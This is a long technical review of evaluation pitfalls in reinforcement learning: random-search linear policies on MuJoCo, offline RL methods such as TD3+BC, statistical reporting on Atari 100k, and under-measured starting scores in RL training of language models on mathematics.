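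The comparison favours random search in two ways. Mania and colleagues tuned it separately for each task on the same three seeds whose scores they reported. They also changed the reward. Four of the tasks give a bonus for every step the robot stays up. On Humanoid the bonus is 5 points, so standing still for a full episode earns almost 5,000. Random search got stuck on policies that stood still, so the team subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for the final scores. The bonus also weakens older results. The Q-Prop paper counted the episodes needed to reach a return of 2,500 on Humanoid, which a robot can earn by standing still for 500 steps.

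Random search also needed little computation. On a machine with 48 processors, it reached a return of 6,000 on Humanoid in a median of 21 minutes. Evolution strategies, an earlier and more elaborate random search that trains neural networks, took 10 minutes on 1,440 processors, about 15 times as much processor time.

### One hundred seeds

Random search takes little compute, so Mania and colleagues could rerun the tuned settings on 100 new seeds per task. It succeeded on about 70% of the seeds on every task but Walker2d, where the rate was only 20%. At that rate, three new seeds would all succeed about once in 125 tries, yet all three seeds in the earlier Walker2d test had succeeded, after a respectable average of 24,000 episodes. The most likely reason is that the team had picked the settings that did best on those three seeds.

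Some of the failed runs would have succeeded with more training, while others had settled on a poor way of moving. On Humanoid, some seeds produced policies that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. Changing the hyperparameters within the tuning grid affected the success rate about as much as changing the seed.

The team also argued that researchers usually measure sample efficiency by counting the episodes in the final run but not those used for tuning, so more tuning can make an algorithm look as if it needs less data.

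### Three versions of the Hopper

The MuJoCo results also depend on details of the task. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compared algorithms on the OpenAI Gym Hopper, the same task without early termination, and the Hopper in DeepMind's Control Suite. The DeepMind robot has one more joint and earns a reward between 0 and 1 per step. Its episodes always last 1,000 steps, so a fallen robot earns nothing for the rest of the episode.

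They trained SAC and two model-based methods, MBPO and ALM, with 30 seeds each. Model-based methods learn to predict how the environment responds. On the Gym Hopper, MBPO and ALM did as well as SAC or better. On the DeepMind Hopper, they earned no reward, while SAC learned something but struggled. Testing on only one Hopper could therefore put either SAC or the model-based methods ahead.

The early ending explains only part of the reversal. Removing it made MBPO worse on the Gym Hopper, but SAC and ALM scored about the same. Hyperparameters may explain some of the rest, because all these methods were developed on the Gym version, but moderate retuning did not fix MBPO or ALM. Another model-based method, TD-MPC2, does well on the DeepMind Hopper, so the result does not count against model-based methods in general.

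### Where linear policies stand now

The linear results show that the standard MuJoCo tasks could not prove that control needs a deep network. They don't show that linear policies would do well on harder tasks, and the results on the harder walker are evidence that they wouldn't. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) goes further, suggesting that the benchmarks reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning to walk sensibly.

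No one appears to have rerun linear policies against the strongest methods of 2025 and 2026. The nearest comparison is with the PPO runs that Colletti and Holzinger published in 2026, which also lasted one million steps. Random search's 2018 scores are higher on Hopper (3,047 against 2,598) and HalfCheetah (2,345 against 1,955) and far lower on Walker2d (894 against 3,717). PPO is not the strongest current method, and the random search figures are peak scores on the seeds used for tuning, so this comparison is weak evidence of how linear policies would do against the strongest methods.

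### TD3+BC: one added term

In offline RL, the agent cannot try an action to see what happens, so the value network has to estimate the return of actions missing from the data. Some of these estimates are far too high. The policy learns to prefer the overestimated actions, and no new experience corrects the mistake. Most offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions, often with additional networks.

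Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the smallest change that would make an existing algorithm work offline. They started from TD3, which, like its predecessor DDPG, moves the policy towards actions that a network $Q(s,a)$ scores highly. They added a behaviour-cloning term, which penalizes the policy for departing from the recorded action $a$:

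$$\pi = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\right], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |Q(s_i,a_i)|}$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the recorded data. Dividing by the average size of $Q$ keeps the two terms in balance whatever the scale of the rewards. $\alpha$ was 2.5 on every task, so if the average $|Q|$ is 250, $\lambda$ is $2.5 / 250 = 0.01$. For a single joint, if $Q$ then rises by 40 per unit of action, the best action is $0.01 \times 40 / 2 = 0.2$ above the recorded one. A steeper $Q$ moves the policy further from the data. The only other change to TD3 was to normalize the states over the whole data set.

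The main test of TD3+BC used 15 data sets from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data. Policies ranging from random to expert recorded the data in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 100 to an expert.

| Method | Total over 15 data sets | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning alone | 595 ± 92 | – |
| CQL | 764 ± 62 | 4 h 11 min |
| Fisher-BRC | 975 ± 108 | 2 h 12 min |
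| TD3+BC | 979 ± 33 | 39 min |

TD3+BC's lead over Fisher-BRC is far smaller than the spread between seeds, so the two methods tied. Its lead over CQL is less certain, because CQL's released code produces lower scores than those in its paper.

Scores also depend on the data set version. On Hopper data from a medium-quality policy, TD3+BC scored 99.5 with version 0 of D4RL and 59.3 with version 2, using the same settings. A paper that mixed versions could report a 40-point gain or loss on that task without any change to the algorithm.

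### Removing the extra changes from the other methods

CQL and Fisher-BRC both build on SAC, and both change more than their main idea requires. CQL uses larger networks and a lower learning rate for the policy, trains the policy by imitation first, and picks the best of ten sampled actions at test time. Fisher-BRC also uses larger networks and adds a constant bonus to every reward. Both drop a term from SAC's value target. When Fujimoto and Gu removed these changes but kept the main ideas, performance fell sharply on many of the data sets.

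The drop in performance shows that CQL and Fisher-BRC needed their extra changes. It doesn't show that their main ideas were useless, because an idea and a code change can depend on each other, as in the two-by-two comparison of PPO and TRPO. Retuning the simplified versions might also have recovered some of the lost performance. But neither paper had mentioned separate data sets for tuning, so Fujimoto and Gu assumed that the developers had chosen the changes on the benchmark itself. They also checked whether normalizing states had given TD3+BC an unfair advantage, and found that adding it to CQL and Fisher-BRC made little difference.

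In 2025, *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* still found large, unnecessary code differences between offline algorithms and the algorithms they are based on, even in popular single-file libraries. It provides new implementations, including one of TD3+BC, whose code differs only where the algorithms themselves differ.

TD3+BC also had failures. On Walker2d data that was half random and half expert, it scored 29, while CQL scored 100. In the AntMaze tasks, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, TD3+BC scored over 70 in the smallest maze and almost 0 in the largest.

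### Choosing settings in the live environment

Offline RL is meant for situations where trying out a policy is expensive or dangerous. Yet researchers commonly train many policies with different settings, run them all in the simulator and report the best, which a hospital or a factory could not do. Fujimoto and Gu chose even TD3+BC's $\alpha$ by testing five values on two Hopper data sets, though they left the seed they used for this out of their results.

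Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, proposed reporting scores by online evaluation budget, the number of trained policies a user can try in the real environment. For each budget, they estimate the best score a user would get on average by picking policies at random. If three policies score 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, a budget of one gives 2,000 on average, two gives 2,667 and three gives 3,000.

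They applied this to published results on a Hopper task:

| Method | Settings tried | Budget 1 | Budget 3 | Budget 8 | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| PLAS | 15 | 1,475 | 1,996 | 2,316 | 2,507 |
| CRR | 12 | 1,013 | 1,477 | 1,636 | 1,668 |
| BREMEN | 12 | 883 | 1,318 | 1,691 | 1,795 |

A conventional results table would contain only the last column, where CQL leads plain imitation by 30%, but a user who could test only three policies would do slightly better with imitation. The last column also compares the best of 30 settings with the best of 3. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov gave each method the same number of settings in new experiments on building energy, stock trading and an industrial simulator. Imitation was still competitive with CQL and TD3+BC at small budgets.

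A user could also choose policies from the recorded data alone, for instance by preferring those whose actions stay closest to that data. No such rule was best in every case, and random choice was sometimes as good. The approach scores only the best policy found, which is a limitation for safety because a user who tests eight policies on a real machine also has to run the worst one.

### TD3+BC against the methods of 2025 and 2026

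*What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes the D4RL tasks as saturated since 2024. Recent papers often use OGBench, a harder benchmark with larger mazes, a humanoid robot and object manipulation. Cheng, Hou and colleagues ran TD3+BC on 50 OGBench tasks in *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026). TD3+BC averaged 35, ahead of ReBRAC (31), its more elaborate successor; IFQL (30), which generates actions in several steps with a flow model; and IQL (23).

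ReBRAC is TD3+BC with larger networks, larger batches, layer normalization and a penalty on the value network, so a lower score for ReBRAC suggests that it needed more tuning. *Guided Flow Policy* (2025) reports that rerunning ReBRAC gave substantially better results than earlier papers had published.

TD3+BC does worst when data is scarce. In tests by Cheng and colleagues with only 10,000 recorded steps per D4RL task, it averaged 13.6, behind ReBRAC (21.8), IQL (31.4) and IFQL (44.0). On expert Walker2d data it scored 2.7, compared with 110 on the full data set in Fujimoto and Gu's experiments.

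The best methods are now far ahead on OGBench. Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026), in *ReBRAC-v2*, report average scores of 43.6 for FQL, 52.1 for GFP, 52.3 for DriftQL and 74.8 for their own ReBRAC-v2 over the same ten groups of tasks. FQL, GFP and DriftQL all use generative models as policies. On the largest humanoid maze, ReBRAC-v2 scored 72, while TD3+BC scored 2 in separate tests by Cheng and colleagues.

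ReBRAC-v2 keeps the outline of TD3+BC, with a value network, a policy guided by it and a penalty for departing from the data, but it is no longer a small method. It has a 14-layer generative policy and four value networks, and its shared settings came from about 600 trials on six OGBench tasks. The other recent methods ran with their published settings, so some of ReBRAC-v2's lead may come from tuning. On the 40 tasks that Tarasov and Katzschmann did not use for tuning, it still led DriftQL by 20 points, although those tasks share robots and data with the tuning tasks.

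Tarasov and Katzschmann acknowledge that they chose settings by running policies in the simulator. For each OGBench group, they compared 16 pairs of penalty weights with four seeds each, so they tested 64 trained policies. ReBRAC-v2 also scored far below GFP on one group, a two-cube task (8.3 against 40.1).

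## Atari 100k: rankings drawn from a handful of runs

In Atari 100k, unlike in offline benchmarks, the agent collects its own experience, but it gets only about two hours of play per game. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark to measure data efficiency, or how much an agent learns from limited experience. By the end of 2020 the best published score had almost tripled. Re-examinations traced part of this progress to weak baselines, too few runs and changes in how researchers scored agents.

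### Twenty-six games and one number

In Atari 100k, the agent takes 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. The game repeats each action for four frames, so this is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play at 60 frames per second. Kaiser and colleagues chose games in which their own method or Rainbow did better than random play after that much experience.

Raw scores differ enormously between games, so researchers convert them to a human-normalized score:

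$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Each game's score is normalized so that random play gets 0 and a professional human tester gets 1. Researchers still use reference scores from 2015, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists for all 26 games. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the human 30.5, so an agent that scores 16.1 gets a normalized score of 0.5.

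Agents can score much higher on this scale in some games than in others. In Boxing the human scored only 12.1 points. *NASDAQ* (2026), a paper on a deep RL method of that name, reports 75 points, a normalized score of 6.2. Boxing alone accounts for about a quarter of the method's mean of 0.93 over the 26 games. In Private Eye the human scored 69,571, so agents that score around 100 get a normalized score of 0.001.

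Most early papers averaged a few runs per game and then took the median of the 26 averages, so that a few easy games wouldn't decide the result. They used few runs because each one needed a lot of compute. One run of Kaiser and colleagues' method on one game took more than three weeks, so five runs on every game would take over seven years of machine time.

### SimPLe against a retuned Rainbow

That method, SimPLe, is model-based. It plays the real game for 6,400 steps, trains a network to predict the next screen and reward, and then trains a policy with PPO inside the predicted game. It repeats this cycle 15 times. The policy trains on about 15 million simulated steps generated from about 100,000 real ones.

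Kaiser and colleagues compared SimPLe with Rainbow, an improved version of deep Q-learning. Rainbow needed at least twice as much experience to reach SimPLe's score on more than half of the games, and more than ten times as much on Freeway. They had tuned Rainbow carefully, but for one million steps rather than the 100,000 used in the test.

Rainbow stores its experience and learns from random samples of it. With the standard settings it collects 20,000 steps before it starts learning and then updates the network once every four steps. In a run of 100,000 steps this allows only 20,000 updates. Two re-examinations let it learn more from each step:

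| Version of Rainbow | Steps before learning starts | Updates per step | Updates in 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 20,000 | 1/4 | 20,000 |
| Data-efficient Rainbow (DER) | 1,600 | 1 | 98,400 |
| Overtrained Rainbow (OTRainbow) | 20,000 | 8 | 640,000 |

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides introduced DER in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019). They argued that replaying stored experience resembles using a perfect model of the game, though only for situations the agent has already met, so an imperfect model that starts from those same situations should give no advantage. DER also predicts returns from 20 steps of reward instead of 3, and has a smaller network and a higher learning rate. In an ablation, returning to one update every four steps hurt more than shortening the 20 steps to 5. Quadrupling the batch size to replay as much data in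 fewer updates was also significantly worse than updating at every step.

They reported that DER's median was roughly 25% above SimPLe's and that DER scored higher in 17 of the 26 games. The per-game table in the same paper gives DER 16 wins and a median of 0.161 against SimPLe's 0.098, a wider gap, so the headline figures may come from a different evaluation.

Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, built OTRainbow and reported a median human-normalized score of 20.4%, against 10.2% for SimPLe and 2.3% for the Rainbow baseline in the SimPLe paper. On Freeway, OTRainbow scored 25.0, SimPLe 16.7 and the earlier Rainbow 0.1. An OTRainbow run finished within 24 hours on eight processor cores. Kielak's human and random reference scores differ from the usual ones, which widens the gap between OTRainbow and SimPLe. With the usual reference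 scores, the same raw scores give medians of about 20% for OTRainbow and 13% for SimPLe.

Kielak found the same pattern in a second method, Episodic Backward Update, which learns from whole episodes at once. Its developers had reported that it beat deep Q-learning on 20 of 25 games, but it won on 14 against a version of deep Q-learning that updated at every step.

Kaiser and colleagues improved SimPLe after their first preprint, and the final version of their paper reports a tie with the retuned Rainbows, with each side winning 13 games. The tie undermines the claim that data efficiency on this benchmark requires a learned model, but it does not show that the model was useless. SimPLe scored 62,584 on Crazy Climber, while OTRainbow scored 21,328. That gap is hard to attribute to the number of updates, since OTRainbow already made 32 times as many per step as standard Rainbow.

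### Medians from 5, 10 and 20 runs

DER and OTRainbow became the comparison methods for the next group of papers. CURL added a training signal for recognizing two crops of the same screen, and DrQ trained on randomly shifted copies of the screen. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) introduced SPR, which trains the network to predict its own future internal representations. It compared the published medians:

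| Method | Median human-normalized score |
|---|---|
| SimPLe | 0.144 |
| DER | 0.161 |
| CURL | 0.175 |
| OTRainbow | 0.204 |
| DrQ | 0.268 |
| SPR | 0.415 |

Most of these medians rest on five runs per game, SPR's on ten and CURL's on twenty. The table has no error bars, although some gaps between the medians are tiny. The median over 26 games is the average of the two middle scores, which for DER were Ms. Pac-Man (0.135) and Frostbite (0.188). If DER had scored as low on Frostbite as SimPLe did in the first preprint, its median would have fallen from 0.161 to 0.121, with the other 25 scores unchanged.

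### One hundred runs per game

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much such medians vary by chance. They trained DER, OTRainbow, CURL, DrQ and SPR 100 times on each game, for a total of 18,200 runs including variants. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from this pool, as if many teams had each published a paper, and computed the median for each set.

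The medians varied so much that the published order was unreliable. Two rankings changed:

- **DER and OTRainbow.** The published medians put OTRainbow ahead, 0.204 to 0.161. With 100 runs per game, DER was probably the better of the two.
- **DER and CURL.** CURL's published median was higher, but the CURL paper had scored agents by a maximum where DER's had used performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the way CURL had been scored, DER came out far above CURL's published result. With the same protocol for both, DER was better.

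More runs would have corrected the first ranking, where the problem was chance. They would not have corrected the second, because its protocol took a maximum, which raises the score however many runs there are.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that the median score across games is biased when it is computed from a few runs. Suppose an agent scores either 0 or 0.4 with equal probability on two games and always scores 1 on a third. Its true averages are 0.2, 0.2 and 1, so the true median is 0.2. With one run per game, the median is 0.4 whenever the agent scores 0.4 on at least one of the first two games, which happens three times in four, so the expected median is 0.3. Averaging more runs per game reduces this bias. For SPR, the median from 5 runs was on average about 0.03 higher than from 100 runs, more than a third of SPR's lead of about 0.08 over a version of DrQ with different exploration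 settings.

The 95% confidence intervals for the median stayed wide until each game had 50 to 100 runs. Even with 100 runs, two identical SPR experiments could differ by as much as 20%.

### Four tools for comparing a few runs

Few teams can do 100 runs per game, so Agarwal and colleagues proposed ways to get more information from a small number of runs and released them in a software library called rliable.

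**The interquartile mean (IQM)** pools the scores of all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarter, and averages the rest. For example, the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 1.1, 1.3 and 4.0 have a mean of 1.0, half of which comes from the last score. Their median is 0.5, and their IQM, the average of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1, is 0.6. If the best score doubled to 8.0, the mean would rise to 1.5, while the median and the IQM would stay the same. The IQM varies less between sets of runs than the median does because it uses half of the scores.

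**Stratified bootstrap intervals** show the uncertainty that comes from having few runs. The method resamples each game's runs separately so that every game stays equally represented, drawing with replacement as many runs as the game originally had. It then computes the IQM of the resampled scores. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the IQMs form the interval.

*MHWA* (2026) reports three runs on each of 14 Atari games. The IQM was 0.884, with an interval from 0.736 to 1.031, or 17% either side. The IQM from one run per game was 0.837, 0.922 or 0.844, depending on the run. On Atlantis the three runs scored 3.3 million, 1.1 million and 0.7 million, but the IQM excludes all three because they are so far above the human score.

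**A performance profile** plots, for every threshold $\tau$, the share of runs that scored above it, giving each game equal weight:

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[x_{m,n} > \tau\right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of games, $N$ the number of runs per game and $x_{m,n}$ the score of run $n$ on game $m$. Of the eight scores above, half exceed 0.5 and three-eighths exceed 1. If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, that method has a larger fraction of runs above every score threshold. If the curves cross, the better method depends on whether a user cares more about the weak runs or the strong ones.

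**The probability of improvement** is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of another on a randomly chosen game. Suppose method A scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 on a game and method B scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A wins six of the nine pairings, so the probability is 67%. Ties count as half a win, and the final figure is the average over all games. A value of 50% means that neither method tends to win. The size of a win doesn't affect the measure, so a method that is only slightly better on every game can reach 100%.

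In the paper, claimed improvements on Procgen, a benchmark of randomly generated video games, were only 50% to 70% likely. This range is a probability of improvement, not an error rate, and later surveys sometimes misattribute it to Atari 100k.

### What an aggregate leaves out

The IQM is meant to limit the influence of a few outlier runs. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that on Atari 100k it mostly removes whole games, because scores differ much more between games than between seeds. Five runs on each of 26 games give 130 scores, and the IQM drops about 32 at each end, roughly as many as six games produce. An agent could double its score on the six hardest games and barely change the IQM. The paper divides the games into 13 where agents do comparatively well, such as Boxing and Krull, and 13 where humans do, such as Private Eye and Seaquest.

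The optimality gap, another measure in Agarwal and colleagues' library, is sensitive to scores on the hard games. It is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually 1, with any score above the target counted as a shortfall of zero. For the eight scores given earlier, it is 0.425. Omi and colleagues report it alongside the IQM, since neither number is enough alone.

The IQM can also hide failures. *SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration, compares several ways of choosing goals for an agent. One version came second by IQM but fifth by median, because some of its runs collapsed in the two hardest mazes and the IQM discarded those runs.

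Like the standard error, the intervals narrow as researchers add runs. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore regard them as unsuitable for showing how much a single run can be trusted, which matters to someone who will train one agent and use it.

The bootstrap also treats the 26 games as fixed. It estimates how much the results would vary if the experiment were repeated on the same games with new seeds, but not whether they would hold on other games. This limitation matters more because Kaiser and colleagues kept only games where SimPLe or Rainbow had learned something. Agarwal and colleagues describe in an appendix how to resample the games too, which generally gives wider intervals. Intervals over seeds also don't account for differences in code, such as the episode limit that Hundal and colleagues found caused the gap on Atlantis.

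### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Many recent Atari papers use these tools. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) prefers the IQM with a bootstrap interval to the mean with a standard error, because Atari scores are skewed and a few very high runs inflate the mean. *From Observations to Events* (2026) reports the mean, median, IQM and optimality gap with intervals, plus performance profiles and probabilities of improvement. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses the IQM and performance profiles.

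The number of runs has hardly grown. That last paper used five per game, as Kaiser and colleagues had in 2019, and *MHWA* used three. Five runs can leave the score on a single game very uncertain. In *NASDAQ*, SPR averaged 180 points on Bank Heist, with an interval from 34 to 432, or 0.03 to 0.57 on the normalized scale.

Comparisons with published results remain a weak point. *NASDAQ* gives intervals for the methods its team ran, but not for DreamerV3, whose scores it copies from the original paper. DreamerV3 has the highest mean in that table, 1.25. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) tests a method called Wayfarer on ten games over 200 million frames. It uses five runs for most methods but four for DreamerV3, because some games had only four published runs.

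The part of training that is scored can also change a comparison. The Wayfarer paper's main results average the last 10% of training. When its team averaged all of training instead, Wayfarer's position improved, and it matched or beat DreamerV3 on every aggregate. Both scores are legitimate, but averaging over all of training favours an agent that learns early.

Statistical tools do not prevent tuning on the test games either. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) chose the weight of one term in its training objective by a search on Alien and Amidar, then reported results on all 26 benchmark games, including those two. The effect is probably small with only two of the 26 games involved, and the selected value was the one SPR already used.

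### Rankings at 100,000 steps and at 200 million frames

Researchers who worked on Atari 100k took their comparison methods from research on the full benchmark, which allows 200 million frames per game. Rainbow was among the best there, so it seemed the natural method to beat. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, tested whether a high rank at 200 million frames carries over to 100,000 steps. The study trained seven versions of deep Q-learning in both settings. These are the results at 100,000 steps:

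| Algorithm | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |
| Double Q-learning | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| Prioritized replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| QRDQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |

C51, QRDQN and IQN predict the whole distribution of possible returns instead of the average, and methods of this kind score highest when trained on 200 million frames. When trained for 100,000 steps, each of the three had less than half the median score of dueling, a 2016 design that estimates the value of the state and the advantage of each action separately.

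The result changes how much credit DrQ deserves. DrQ adds image shifts to a dueling network, but its developers compared it with DER and OTRainbow, not with the dueling network alone. Korkmaz calculates that DrQ's published gain of 82% over DER shrinks to 11% over the dueling network, and that the dueling network beats Agarwal and colleagues' re-run of DrQ by 15%. The percentages depend on which published DrQ score is used. The SPR paper's score of 0.268 gives DrQ gains of 66% over DER and 16% over the dueling network.

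Korkmaz explains the reversal with a theorem about a simpler kind of agent, whose value estimates are weighted sums of $d$ features. Leaving out the episode length and logarithmic factors, the reward such an agent loses over $K$ episodes, compared with the best policy, grows like

$$d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\,\mathcal{I}K$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ measures how badly the features can represent the true values. The first term is the cost of learning many weights, and the second is the cost of a model that is too crude. Compare a small model with $d = 10$ and $\mathcal{I} = 0.1$ to a larger one with $d = 40$ and $\mathcal{I} = 0.01$. After 2,000 episodes the formula gives about 1,080 for the small model and 1,910 for the large one. After a million episodes it gives about 326,000 and 103,000, so the order has reversed.

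The theorem proves that such reversals can happen, but it does not prove Korkmaz's conclusion that a ranking at 200 million frames carries no information about one at 100,000 steps. The order of SimPLe and PPO also depended on the budget. SimPLe led at 100,000 steps but had lost its lead by 500,000.

Korkmaz gave all the algorithms the hyperparameters from the DrQ paper, which the DrQ team had chosen for an agent with a dueling network, so they may suit dueling better than C51 or IQN. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also found that good settings often fail to carry over between short and long training. In Korkmaz's table, dueling has the highest median and 20th percentile, but double Q-learning and C51 have higher means. Korkmaz reports standard errors but not IQM, the measure designed for scores this uneven.

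## Reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning: gains over an under-measured starting model

An Atari agent starts from random weights, so before training it scores about the same as random play. A language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining on a large part of the web, and it can already solve many of the test problems. The reported gain is the score after training minus the score before it, so measuring the starting model 15 points too low makes the gain 15 points too high. In 2025 several groups argued over how much of a series of surprising results on mathematical reasoning came from this error.

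### Training on answers that a program can check

Here the language model is the policy. The state is the question plus the text written so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is one complete answer. A program compares the final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It suits mathematics because a program can score answers without a human judge or a second network.

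Most of the studies use GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question the model writes a group of answers, often 16. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The group mean serves as the baseline. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, and the update uses PPO's clipped objective.

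### A coin flip as the reward

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO for 300 steps to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion weights that its developer, Alibaba, had given extra training on mathematics. They changed only the reward rule and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before GRPO training.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain in points | Final score |
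|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the known solution | 29.1 | 78.5 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's commonest answer | 27.1 | 76.5 |
| Incorrect | it matches that commonest answer, on questions where it is wrong | 24.1 | 73.5 |
| Random | a coin lands heads | 21.4 | 70.8 |
| Format | it contains a boxed result | 13.8 | 63.2 |

An earlier version of the paper reported a gain of 28.8 points from correct rewards. By either figure, a reward that carries no information about the answers produced about three-quarters as large a gain.

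The random and incorrect rewards did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo, two other families of open models, and sometimes made them worse. Many RLVR papers had tested their methods only on Qwen models, so Shao and colleagues advised researchers to test on several families.

### A starting score of 49% or 64%

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven widely shared papers, including three that rewarded the model's own confidence, one on training with a single example, and *Spurious Rewards*. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with a reference score from Qwen's official reports or from the standardized re-test in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Most of the papers reported a much lower score than the reference. In quite a few cases, even the trained model scored below the reference score for the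 untrained model. Chandak and colleagues suspected that the low scores came from unsuitable prompts, poor extraction of the final answer, the wrong sampling settings and tight limits on answer length.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500 in the re-test, 14.9 points above the figure in *Spurious Rewards*. Prabhu is an author of both the critique and the re-test, but two other groups had measured similar scores of 63.6% and 64.8%. Chance cannot explain the 14.9-point gap, since the standard deviation of a score on 500 questions is at most 2.2 points.

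With 64.3% as the starting score, the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 to 14.2 points, and the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 to 6.5. The format reward's gain becomes a loss of 1.1 points. But these figures compare scores before and after training from two different test setups. A commenter on the critique pointed out that a better setup might also add 15 points to the trained models' scores, which would leave the gains unchanged.

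Shao and colleagues' own appendix contains evidence on this point. They tested the untrained model with five prompts:

| Prompt | Untrained score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 |
| The words "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 |
| Prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6 |
| Prompt from another RL project, SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2 |
| A paragraph of Latin placeholder text | 68.8 |

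They then trained the model with each prompt. Its starting scores with the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts were up to 14 points apart, but its final scores were similar. If correct rewards lead to about 78% with all three prompts, the gain is 29 points with the default prompt and about 15 with SimpleRL-Zoo's. This is good evidence against a flat 15-point bonus for both models. It is not conclusive, because the team trained a separate model for each prompt rather than testing one trained model in two setups.

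*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with Qwen's chat template, the markers that frame a text as a dialogue. The base model had never trained on those markers, and adding them sharply lowered its score. Much of the apparent gain from RL only restored the score the model had reached without the template, though training with random rewards still raised it somewhat further.

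The critics agreed with the commenter that the proper test was to run every model, before and after training, in one reliable setup. They had not done so because they knew of no released weights for the trained models. They now asked only whether RL has improved a model's reasoning if changing the test settings alone gives a higher score. By the end, the two sides nearly agreed that the papers offered too little evidence for their conclusions, which is a weaker criticism than saying the gains were false.

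### Thirty questions and twenty seeds

Many of these papers also report results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 questions from an American mathematics contest, where one answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine finished models 20 times each on AIME 2024, the 40 questions of AMC 2023 and MATH-500. The seed affected only how a finished model sampled its answers, so the spread in scores leaves out the differences between training runs.

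They describe the standard deviation across seeds as 5 to 15 points. The upper figure cannot be a standard deviation. If the model answers each question independently with probability $p_i$ of being right, the standard deviation of its score on 30 questions is

$$\frac{1}{30}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{30} p_i(1-p_i)} \;\le\; \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 9.1 \text{ points}$$

The limit applies only when the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. The 15 points are more likely the gap between the best and worst runs. Twenty runs with a standard deviation of 4 typically span about 15 points, and the standard deviations in the team's results table are mostly between 3 and 7 on AIME 2024.

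The test settings also changed the scores. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its next token, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set total.

| What varied | Largest change reported |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Computing cluster (five compared) | 8 points on AIME 2024 |
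| Evaluation software (two compared) | 4.5 points on AIME 2024 |

The last row comes from three seeds per program. The other model in that comparison scored 26.6 with both programs, so the 4.5-point difference may be due to chance. Higher temperatures raised peak scores but made scores less stable, and short limits on answer length cut off long solutions and lowered the score.

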